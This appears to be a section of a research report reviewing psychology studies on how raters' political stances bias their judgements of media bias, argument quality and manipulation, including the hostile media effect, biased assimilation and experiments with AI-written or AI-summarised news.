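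Partisan bias probably depends on how much room for interpretation a judgment leaves. In a proofreading experiment, American partisans looked for writing errors in a text attributed to either a Democrat or a Republican. Democrats found an average of 9.7 mistakes when they thought the writer was a Democrat and 9.9 when they thought the writer was a Republican. Republicans found 8.1 in a text by a fellow Republican and 8.4 in one by a Democrat. Both differences go in the partisan direction, but they're tiny. Whether a word is misspelled is less open to interpretation than whether a crowd is blocking a building, and whether a tactic is manipulative is at least as open to interpretation as the latter.

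### Coercion and manipulation

Kahan and his co-authors asked about coercion, which works differently from manipulation. Coercion takes away a person's options or attaches a threat to them. A pedestrian who can't reach the door knows that something is stopping them, and their reasoning is unaffected. Manipulation leaves the options open but interferes with how the person chooses between them, often without their noticing. The two overlap when manipulation takes the form of pressure, such as shouting in a stranger's face until they give up and go home.

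The jurors' task does resemble a manipulation rater's in one respect, since jurors have to judge intention and the effect on other people's minds, as a rater does with a leaflet. An article excerpt from the Cultural Cognition Project (2014) lists the questions that decide such a case, including whether the protesters meant "to intimidate or only persuade" and whether onlookers were truly frightened or merely offended.

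People's stance can change whether they see a blocked doorway, and it plausibly affects judgements of manipulation even more, because manipulation is vaguer. But the doorway effect may have been unusually large, since abortion and gay rights were among the most heated issues in American politics at the time and a video of shouting strangers is more provoking than most written messages. The nudge studies can't settle the question because their index combines "coercive" and "manipulative".

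Tannenbaum's results for officials and mayors suggest that experience doesn't protect against this bias, but a follow-up to the protest study found that judges did resist it. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether a police officer had broken a disclosure law by tipping off a centre that a job applicant was secretly an activist from the other side of the abortion debate. The centre was either pro-life or pro-choice, depending on the version.

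The judges were as divided as the public in their cultural values, but only the public's reading of the law followed those values. Lawyers also mostly agreed with one another whichever centre the officer had helped. Law students were divided. When the officer had helped the pro-life centre, 86% of egalitarian individualists thought he had broken the law, compared with 63% of hierarchical communitarians.

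The difference between the judges and the mayors may come from their tasks. Lawyers spend years learning a shared way to read statutes, but nobody gets comparable training in how to tell whether a default option is manipulative. The judges' good result in interpreting a law might therefore not carry over to other kinds of judgement. Nobody has tested whether they would also have agreed about who was blocking the door.

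## News coverage that both sides call hostile

In the protest experiment, people disagreed about what had happened on a tape. With television news, viewers who dislike a report can also blame its editor. Supporters of opposing causes often both complain that the same report favours the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

The effect is odd because people usually find support for their existing views in mixed evidence, a habit that the next section covers with research on arguments. One might therefore expect a balanced report to please both sides.

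### The Beirut broadcasts

In September 1982, after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatilla. American networks covered the killings at length, including the question of how far Israel was responsible. Over the next six weeks, for *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 Stanford students to watch 36 minutes of this coverage from six news programmes.

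Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. The researchers had approached pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations, where some of the students came from, to get enough committed people. The two camps already disagreed about the facts. On average, the pro-Israeli students gave Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students gave it 57%. All three groups saw the same tape and then filled in a questionnaire.

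| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

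Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. A general habit of complaining can't explain the gap in the first row, because someone who criticises all television news still has to say which side it favours.

The neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli group on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage was hostile to Israel. Americans who call themselves neutral may have leaned towards Israel without realising it. Also, only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict agreed with the pro-Israeli group, while those who rated their knowledge about as highly as the typical partisan did were roughly midway between the two partisan groups. The researchers had no independent measure of how fair the programmes were, so they couldn't say which group was nearer the truth.

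### Different standards or different content

Suppose a news report divides the blame for the massacre evenly. A student who thinks Israel was mostly responsible can describe the report accurately and still call it unfair, since a fair report would presumably have blamed Israel more. A student who thinks Israel was hardly responsible will object for the opposite reason. Vallone and colleagues think this accounts for part of the effect. It doesn't require anyone to misperceive the report, and it is the same explanation as the one about factual beliefs and the police-camera leaflets.

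They also think the two camps perceived or remembered different content. The pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while the pro-Israeli students said 16%. Either the two groups noticed different things, or they classified the same remarks differently.

The table suggests that the camps may have reached their complaints in different ways. The pro-Israeli students reported nearly the same content as the neutral students but still called the programmes more biased, which looks like a difference in standards. The pro-Arab students described the content noticeably differently from the neutral students. When the researchers statistically controlled for how favourable each student thought the content was, a large gap in perceived bias remained between the two camps, so different accounts of the content can't be the whole explanation.

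Vallone and colleagues doubt that the students simply had different thresholds for calling a remark "unfavourable", because each camp also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Partisans would surely prefer to believe that neutral people will come round to their view, so this pessimism suggests that they really did see the programme as hostile. The argument is decent, but a student who has just called a report hostile may feel obliged to add that it will do damage.

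The coverage probably did not do the damage that partisans feared. *Hostile Media Perceptions* (Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther, 2002) describes a 1989 experiment in which Richard Perloff showed news footage of the war in Lebanon to students who favored neither side. Their attitudes to Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did not change.

Among both pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students at Stanford, those who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41, respectively). Perhaps they could name more of what the programmes had left out. Self-reported knowledge was consistently a better predictor than emotional involvement, but the two were closely correlated (0.74), so it is hard to tell which mattered. The researchers tried to measure knowledge objectively with a 16-question quiz, but disputes about the facts made it hard to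 score.

### Where the effect is weak or absent

The same paper contains good evidence that the effect isn't universal. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who did see favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. So at most about 30% of all the voters surveyed thought the media was hostile to their candidate.

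After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles, and repeatedly found no tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the election. The researchers turned to the Middle East because they wanted stronger partisans.

Christen and colleagues found a similar contrast during a 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS. They wrote a news article that gave the company and the Teamsters union equal space, and sent it to people on both sides. On a scale from −5 (biased against the union) to 5 (biased in its favour), 84 UPS managers and staff gave the article 1.2 on average and 51 Teamsters gave it −1.1. Students who backed neither side rated it close to zero.

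Some other students mildly sympathised with the company or the union. They tended to think the article favoured the side they liked, the reverse of the hostile media effect, although the difference was not statistically significant. Christen and colleagues suggest that belonging to a group actively involved in a dispute matters more than having an opinion about it. They may be right, but the managers and Teamsters also had jobs and money at stake.

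A typical paid annotator is probably more like those students than like a striking delivery driver. Annotators might therefore show no hostile media effect on most topics, where their opinions are mild, and a strong one on a few that matter to them personally.

### The size of the effect

The largest recent estimate comes from *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. It combined 46 results from 23 experimental studies in which opposed groups rated the same item. The average gap between the groups was 0.67 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.93. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average partisan on one side sees more bias against that side than about 75% of partisans on the other side do.

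Hansen and Kim's earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies (2011) found a correlation of 0.296, equivalent to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations. Krismer criticises its statistics and its mixing of experiments with general surveys, but got a similar result.

The Stanford study had the largest effect of all 46, at 2.24 standard deviations, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. Krismer also found that effects have shrunk over the years. The Stanford study is 16 years older than any other in his data, so it must account for some of this trend, but not all of it. All five results from 2001 and 2002 are at least 0.89, while only two of the 25 results from 2012 onwards are that large. Krismer tested whether journals had suppressed weak results and found no sign that they had. The early effects may be larger just because researchers picked the angriest disputes.

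Hansen and Kim found larger effects among more involved people, but Krismer found no difference. However, he counted a study as "high involvement" if its researchers had kept only people with strong opinions, so the Teamsters and UPS managers counted as low involvement. His null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that commitment matters.

Surveys can show more about who feels badly treated by the press, but not whether they are right. Eveland and Shah (2003), in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias*, analysed how strongly 1,131 Americans agreed that most news media are biased against their views. Republicans agreed more than Democrats, and people active in politics agreed more than others. People who often talked politics with those who shared their ideology also agreed more, but this pattern appeared almost entirely among Republicans.

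Eveland and Shah suggest that people learn from their friends what the world is like and then judge the news against that picture. They also mention that prominent conservatives had complained for years about a liberal press, a complaint friends could pass on. The survey can't rule out the reverse, that people who distrust the news seek out like-minded company. *Social media news use and polarized partisan perceptions* (2025) linked like-minded discussion to a wider gap between how hostile people find the other side's outlets and how hostile they find their own, and discussion across political lines to a narrower one.

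Closed-mindedness doesn't seem to be the main reason people call news coverage hostile. *Who thinks the media is hostile?!* (2024) examined opinions about the coverage of immigrants. People with extremely negative attitudes to immigrants were more likely to call the coverage biased, but neither dogmatism nor intellectual humility was robustly related to calling it biased.

### Who else will read it

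Albert Gunther and his co-authors have a good explanation of why partisans find support in mixed evidence but hostility in balanced news. People reading a research summary consider what it means for their own view. With a newspaper, they also think about the other readers, whom they imagine to be easily swayed, so they look out for anything that could mislead those readers.

Gunther's experiments tested this by presenting the same text either as journalism for a wide audience or as something few people would read, such as a student's essay. Krismer's figures show a much larger gap between the camps when the text seemed to have a wide reach. In one experiment the gap was 0.81 standard deviations with a wide reach and 0.12 without it. In another, on genetically modified food, the gaps were 0.50 and 0.55 with a wide reach, and 0.02 and −0.16 without it.

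Across all the studies, Krismer found an average effect of 0.71 for wide reach and 0.20 for narrow reach, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Only three studies had tested a narrow reach, and the one that didn't come from Gunther's group found about the same effect either way. The idea that wider reach strengthens the effect is plausible, but it needs more independent tests.

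It is also unclear how seriously partisans take their own predictions about other readers. The Teamsters thought the article about the strike was biased against them, yet they estimated that about 69% of Americans supported the strike. The UPS side estimated 51%, and support was 55% in a Gallup poll at the time. Both groups seem to have based their estimates more on their own opinions than on the supposed power of a hostile press.

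This suggests that anyone collecting ratings could take the easy precaution of telling all raters the same thing about who will read the message. A rater who imagines a chatbot's answer going to one curious adult might judge it more leniently than one who imagines it going to millions of voters.

### From bias to manipulation

Calling a news report biased is much like calling a leaflet manipulative, since both accuse somebody of influencing an audience unfairly. The Stanford students also had to guess at intentions, as raters of manipulation do. The pro-Israeli students thought the editors were somewhat anti-Israel (3.8 on the 9-point scale), and the pro-Arab students thought they were clearly pro-Israel (6.9). Both groups judged the editors only from the programmes, so their guesses may simply repeat their complaints about the coverage.

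The comparison fails in one important respect because a news report that takes no side, unlike a leaflet that says "vote yes," has no conclusion for one camp to accept and the other to reject. There is therefore no stance gap for such a report, and it can annoy both camps at once.

Openly slanted news is a closer match to this report's question than balanced news is. Both sides may agree on which way a slanted report leans, but the side it leans against sees a stronger slant. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect. Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media Bias* points out that this effect is more worrying than the original one, because partisans may fail to notice real bias when it suits them. If ratings of manipulation also depend on the rater's stance, raters could likewise miss real manipulation when they agree with the conclusion.

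Krismer found an average relative effect of 0.35 standard deviations in studies where both camps saw bias in the same direction, compared with 0.83 where they saw it in opposite directions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it partly results from how he sorted the studies. He grouped them by whether the two camps' average ratings fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint, and averages on the same side tend to be closer together. Still, 0.35 is a better guess than 0.67 for messages that argue for something. Even that is a guess about ratings of bias rather than manipulation, and a careless journalist can write a biased report without trying to manipulate anyone.

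How a questionnaire asks about bias may also matter. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, found that people saw less bias in a newspaper article when they evaluated specific aspects of it. The study had only 102 participants, so the result is preliminary, but it gives some support for using checklists, such as Google DeepMind's eight manipulative cues, rather than a single question about whether a message is manipulative.

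### News written or summarised by AI

If partisans distrust the journalist more than the text, removing the journalist should make the coverage seem less hostile. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two American experiments with an article that gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against. Each participant read that a reporter, an AI, or the two working together had written it.

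The AI byline reduced perceived hostility by 0.53 points on a 7-point scale in the first experiment (408 people) and by 0.38 in the second (789 people). Since the text was identical, the reduction must have come from beliefs about the author. The joint byline made no overall difference. The AI byline reduced perceived hostility only among people with negative or middling attitudes to AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they speculate that the article exceeded these people's low expectations.

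These experiments date from autumn 2022, when few people had used a capable chatbot. Later results are mixed. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), readers thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025), 2,011 Americans rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the other side's outlets.

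AI can also change the text itself. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles by the AI tools in three web browsers. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and neutral articles nearly always stayed neutral. But the tools toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 23% of those hostile to them. The researchers think this may reflect how the original writers expressed their views, but a Republican reader might see it as bias.

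A language model judged the slant in that study, and partisan readers may not notice the improvement. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model rewrite headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, for conservative readers. In their first experiment, the model only swapped emotive words for milder ones, so that Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it. Conservatives who saw the two versions side by side rated the milder one slightly less biased (59 versus 63 out of 100). But 176 Republicans who saw only one version of each headline trusted the milder ones no more than the originals.

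In the second experiment, the model could also restructure the sentences. The original headline called Trump's move a licence to discriminate, and the new version said it was "viewed as permitting discrimination". This did raise conservatives' trust and their willingness to consider the article's perspective, without lowering liberals' trust in the headlines. Feroz and Kunst see this as a test of whether perceived bias comes from the text or from the reader's identity, and on that reading the text matters. However, the new headline also makes a weaker claim, so conservatives may have trusted it more because they had less to disagree with.

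Feroz and Kunst also had language models simulate each participant. In the first experiment, the simulated readers responded clearly to the milder words, which had no effect on the real readers. In the second, all six models predicted that rewriting would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side, but among the real readers, strength of identification made no difference.

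## Judging arguments for conclusions one rejects

An argument, unlike a balanced news report, has a conclusion that readers can accept or reject. Psychologists have asked people whether a study was well conducted, whether an argument was strong and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Like a question about manipulation, these questions concern how somebody argues, not whether the conclusion is true, though none of them is directly about manipulation.

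### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

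One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers swapped the methods, so that the comparison over time supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others. This makes the experiment a crossover design, with a research method in place of a persuasive tactic. The students saw each result first, then a description of the method with some criticisms of it, and rated the study from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, list the average ratings:

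| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found deterrence: how well conducted | 1.5 | −2.1 | 3.6 |
| Found no deterrence: how well conducted | −1.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Found deterrence: how convincing | 1.4 | −2.1 | 3.5 |
| Found no deterrence: how convincing | −1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

In every row, the side that disliked the result gave the lower rating. The opponents were also harsher overall and gave low ratings even to the study that agreed with them. Averaging the first two gaps removes that general harshness and leaves a gap of about 2.5 points.

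Lord and his co-authors call this biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that supports their views at face value but examine opposing evidence critically. The students' criticisms weren't necessarily wrong. Vallone and colleagues say the students noticed obvious weaknesses in the methods but counted them against a study only when they disliked its result. A rater who correctly points out a fear appeal in the other side's leaflet but ignores the same one in their own side's would be doing much the same.

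The ratings replicate well. Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online in 2014 and found an average gap of about 3 points in ratings of how well the studies were conducted. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation, using essays on two controversial issues.

The experiment is more famous for finding that the students' views became more extreme after they read both studies. This result is much less certain, because the students reported their own change of mind and there was no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixtures of evidence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people's views more extreme, but not often.

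People can call a study poor and still change their minds because of it. If the same is true of manipulation, a rater who flags a leaflet as manipulative may still have been persuaded by it.

### Searching for flaws

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), 54 students rated 14 short arguments on seven issues, including abortion, hitting children and the death penalty. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion, such as "Executions could kill innocent people, so the death penalty should be abolished." Their instructions were to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true.

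On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their views about half as strong as arguments supporting them. They also spent longer reading the arguments against their views. When they later listed their thoughts about some of the conclusions, they wrote mostly rebuttals to the ones they disagreed with. For two of those conclusions, they wrote more than three times as many rebuttals as supporting points.

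Edwards and Smith explain this with what they call a disconfirmation bias. Reading an argument automatically brings some of the reader's beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for objections and rates the argument lower if any turn up. An argument that fits the reader's beliefs doesn't prompt this search, so the reader is more likely to miss its flaws.

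People listed more thoughts when they disagreed with the conclusion, although the difference was clear on only three of the seven issues. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people know more arguments for their own side, just as an opponent of police cameras can more easily name what a leaflet in favour left out. If that were the explanation, people should have listed about as many thoughts whichever conclusion they saw.

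The search doesn't have to come from a wish to reject the conclusion, and Edwards and Smith deliberately left motives out of their model. Their second experiment suggests that emotions still matter, because the bias was stronger in people with strong emotions about an issue. These people also tended to repeat one objection in different words.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, used more realistic material. In two studies, a total of 262 students rated arguments about gun control or affirmative action adapted from the publications of parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association. The researchers repeatedly told them to put their feelings aside. Students who had firm views or knew a lot about politics still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, while those with weak views or little knowledge showed little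 or no bias.

The knowledgeable students and those with firm views also spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer on arguments against their own position. These comparisons rest on small groups, often of about 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the results fit the UPS strike study, in which mildly sympathetic students showed no hostile media effect. They also suggest that hiring politically well-informed raters could widen a stance gap.

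### Spotting bad logic

An argument's strength is partly a matter of opinion, but its logical validity is not. For example, the argument "Everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, therefore cigarettes are healthy" is valid, although one premise is false. Many people call it illogical, but far fewer do when the same argument is about salads, an effect psychologists call belief bias.

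In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) tested how people judge the logic of political arguments. In their first experiment, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 arguments. Half of the arguments were valid, and half had liberal conclusions while the other half had conservative ones. The researchers told participants to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

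Participants judged 73% of the arguments correctly, but they accepted arguments more readily when they liked the conclusion. Liberals and conservatives were therefore each better at spotting bad arguments for the other side's conclusions, but they also rejected more of the other side's valid arguments. The bias was almost equally strong for valid and invalid arguments (an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference). In signal detection terms, disagreement lowered the threshold for calling an argument flawed but didn't make people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

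A second experiment, with 1,489 people, began with a short lesson in logic and practice questions with immediate feedback. The arguments were also more conversational. In one, a judge believes that people may end the life of any living thing that isn't a person, and also that a fetus is a person. She concludes that nobody may end the life of a fetus. This doesn't follow, because her rule covers only things that aren't persons. The bias persisted despite the training, and it also appeared in a nationally representative sample of 1,109 people. But participants got only 53% and 56% right in these two experiments, barely better than guessing, so many probably judged the arguments by their conclusions because the logic was too hard.

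Naming a fallacy is even closer to naming a manipulative tactic. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. The good arguments in these experiments contained statistics or explained a cause, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much. That ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments were, and would presumably shrink if they were worse.

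One comparison avoids this problem. The researchers wrote left-wing and right-wing versions of self-contradictory arguments. The two versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants preferred the version that matched their politics.

Deans-Browne and Singmann also varied whether people stated their own beliefs before or after rating the arguments, and the order made no apparent difference. This counts somewhat against attribute substitution, Tannenbaum's explanation for the nudge results, since stating beliefs first should have reduced any confusion between the two judgments.

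### Why suspicion can be reasonable

A person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of evidence against it. If a kitchen scale shows that a full suitcase weighs 200 grams, the scale is probably broken. Scientists usually check their equipment more carefully after a surprising result than after an expected one. Edwards and Smith defend their students in this way. Looking for flaws takes effort, so it makes sense to look where flaws are likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one.

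Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities using evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a study reports that police cameras reduce street crime. Before seeing it, a supporter of the cameras thought this 80% likely, and an opponent 20%. They agree on everything else: half of such studies are careful, careful studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and careless ones get it 50% of the time.

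The opponent thinks a careful study would report a reduction with probability

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

since it could be right about cameras that work or wrong about cameras that don't. A careless study would report one with probability 0.5. Because the two kinds are equally common, the probability that this study is careful is

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 34%.

For the supporter, the first figure is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the probability that the study is careful is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 60%. The two differ by about 25 points on whether the same study is careful, though neither wants a particular answer. If the study had found no reduction, their figures would swap. A crossover design would therefore show a clear stance gap in both directions even without motivated reasoning.

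By the same rule, the opponent's belief that cameras reduce crime should still rise from 20% to about 37%, even though they think the study is probably careless. Guess and Coppock found roughly this pattern, in which people criticised evidence against their views but still moved towards it. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that even people who evaluate evidence without bias could move further apart after seeing the same studies.

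This defence works best when the rater knows little apart from the result. Someone who can see that a study was careful doesn't need to guess its quality from its conclusion. The Stanford students had only a short description of each method, so some guessing was reasonable. But Gampa's participants had the whole argument, and the truth of the conclusion was irrelevant to the question, so their best excuse is that they found the logic difficult.

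The defence also works only if people already had good reasons for their beliefs, and Edwards and Smith doubt that this is always true on issues such as abortion. It doesn't excuse the students who repeated themselves either, since repeating an objection doesn't make it stronger.

### Separating belief from motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to much of the research. In many experiments, participants read about the same method with either a congenial or an uncongenial result, or read the same information attributed to different parties. Researchers then credit any difference in ratings to motive. But changing the result changes both how congenial and how plausible it seems to each participant. This applies to the death penalty experiment and to the pair of leaflets about police cameras.

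Researchers have since tried to separate the two. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe a design by Michael Thaler. Participants first estimate a number so that they think the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower. They then receive a message, possibly false, saying either that the truth is higher or that it is lower. Since they consider both equally likely, they have no reason to trust one message more than the other. They still tended to trust the message that moved them towards what they'd like to believe. This is good evidence of motive. Trust in a message is also fairly close to what raters of manipulation have to judge, although hardly any real messages take this form.

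Little and Nunnari's own test varies the order in which people see real political information. Someone who simply combines evidence should end up with the same view whichever piece comes first. If a party's endorsement makes people want to believe something, it should have more effect when they see it before the arguments, because it can then influence how they read the arguments.

In their first experiment, participants read about real American ballot proposals, each with an endorsement from one party and reasons for or against it. As in the older studies, participants found reasons that fitted their existing views more persuasive. But showing the endorsement first made no difference, so there was no sign that motive affected their judgments. However, all the proposals had some support and opposition from both parties, and they might not have provoked strong feelings.

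The second experiment randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue a case therefore seems to bias how people read, but evaluating one may not. Most raters only evaluate, although some may treat the rating as a chance to argue.

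Findings also differ on whether thinking harder helps. Taber and Lodge found the most bias among politically knowledgeable students. But *Bayesian or biased?*, which compared people's revised beliefs with those implied by Bayes' theorem, found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the Bayesian result. Both findings may be right, since knowing a lot about politics isn't the same as reasoning carefully.

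Another approach is to pay people for correct answers. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviews experiments on factual questions, such as the unemployment rate under a particular president. In one pair of experiments, participants made errors that flattered their own party 12 percentage points more often than errors that flattered the other. Offering them $1 or $2 for each correct answer cut the gap to 6 points.

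Some of the original gap may have come from cheerleading, in which people know the right answer but give the one that helps their party. Other people may have guessed in their party's favour because they didn't know the answer, and the payment may have made them think harder. Bullock and Lenz warn that these two explanations are hard to tell apart. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, found that partisan gaps in political knowledge were about 40% smaller when the questions didn't encourage guessing.

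Raters could also call a leaflet manipulative to support their own side, even if they privately consider it fair. Researchers can't easily discourage this by paying for correct answers, because they would need an agreed answer key. Letting raters answer "I can't tell" would be easier and might remove some of the guesses.

### Whether left and right are equally biased

If liberals and conservatives are equally biased, a panel with equal numbers of each should roughly cancel the bias out. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, that tested whether people evaluate the same information more favourably when it supports their own politics. The average correlation was 0.245, equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, not a statistically significant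 difference.

Baron and Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the original researchers hadn't designed these experiments to compare the two sides, and had tended to choose issues and materials that made differences unlikely. They also raised the Bayesian objection that, without a standard of accuracy, nobody can say these ratings show irrational bias. They think other research shows that American liberals have better reasoning habits. Ditto and his co-authors answered that a fair comparison has to give both sides a similar motive and opportunity to be biased, and that they had chosen the studies least open to the Bayesian objection.

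It is hard to give both sides equally provocative material. In Gampa's third experiment, liberals agreed with the liberal conclusions only slightly more than with the conservative ones (a difference of 0.39 on the rating scale), while conservatives favored their own side's conclusions by much more (1.48). If conservatives had shown more bias in that experiment, this stronger preference might have been the only reason. Gampa and colleagues therefore decline to say which side is more biased. PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022) covers a later study of logical arguments that also found bias on both left and right.

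The meta-analysis is good evidence that liberals and conservatives both judge information more favorably when it suits their politics, and by similar amounts in experiments of this kind. Baron and Jost are right that it can't show how much of this is irrational, but the same objection would apply to using such experiments to show that conservatives are more biased. Even if the biases are equal on average, they may differ on a particular issue, so a balanced panel is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee balanced judgments.

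### From a false conclusion to a foul method

The Bayesian defence gives a rater good reason to doubt a claim. To justify calling the message manipulative, the rater must also assume that people who argue for false conclusions usually do so dishonestly. This is plausible when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. Somebody who wants to persuade the public that cigarettes are healthy, for example, has few honest arguments available.

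Suppose half of all leaflets are manipulative, and that manipulative leaflets argue for true and false conclusions equally often. If honest leaflets argue for true conclusions 90% of the time, a rater who is sure that a leaflet's conclusion is false should think it 83% likely to be manipulative before reading any further (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)). A rater who is sure that the conclusion is true should say 36% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9)). If honest leaflets argue for true conclusions only 60% of the time, the figures are 56% and 45%. Honest people disagree a great deal on most contested political questions, so a false conclusion is weak evidence of a dishonest method. Where the disagreement is mainly about values, the two sides may not agree on what would make a conclusion false.

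In the experiments, people marked down arguments for conclusions they rejected even when the two sides' arguments were comparable. Gampa and colleagues made half of the arguments on each side valid. Edwards and Smith's arguments for and against each position were about equally strong on average (3.53 and 3.57 out of 7). Participants may have relied on an expectation that serves them well elsewhere, that arguments for conclusions they reject are usually weaker, but they could have judged the arguments in front of them instead.

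The defence can cover ratings of false promises, false urgency and unwarranted fear, because these all depend on the facts. It doesn't cover tactics that are visible on the page, such as telling readers that all their neighbours have already made up their minds, which a rater can identify whatever they think of police cameras. Researchers could ask separately whether a message's claims are false and which tactics it uses, so that a rater who merely disbelieves a leaflet can say so without flagging a tactic.

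## How disagreement affects judgements of motive

A rater can see a leaflet's claim that all the reader's neighbours have made up their minds, but not why the writer made it. Calling the leaflet manipulative usually involves guessing the writer's motive. The rater has to notice that the writer is trying to influence people (detection), decide what the writer was aiming at (attribution) and object to it (condemnation). Whether the rater agrees with the leaflet's conclusion could affect any of these steps.

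The number of flags alone doesn't show whether opponents notice a persuasive tactic more often or judge it more harshly. Suppose 90% of readers on both sides notice that a leaflet in favour of police cameras uses fear. Among the supporters who notice, half think the writer meant to scare people out of thinking, and 45% of those object, so about 20% of all supporters flag the leaflet (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45). Among the opponents who notice, 70% see that aim and 80% of those object, so about 50% of all opponents flag it (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). The gap is 30 points even though both sides notice the fear appeal equally often. It would also be 30 points if 40% of supporters and all opponents noticed the fear appeal, and half of those who noticed on each side flagged it.

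### Recognising an attempt to persuade

The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. In their account, people learn from experience how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, and use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. A shop assistant's compliment about a coat means something different once the customer takes it for a sales technique. The customer may become sceptical or leave, but may also decide that the coat does suit them.

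Margaret Campbell's scale for inferences of manipulative intent (1995) measures how far viewers think an advertiser is trying to persuade them by unfair or inappropriate means. Viewers say, for example, whether the advert's way of persuading seems acceptable, and whether the advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways they don't like. These questions combine what viewers think the advertiser intended with whether they object to it, so a viewer who recognised the manipulation but didn't mind it could get a low score.

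Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, such as the freedom to keep one's own opinion. It can make people dislike a message and its source, or do the opposite of what the source asks. A message that readers already agree with hardly threatens that freedom, so reactance alone could make raters see manipulation more readily when they disagree. Some people are more prone to reactance than others.

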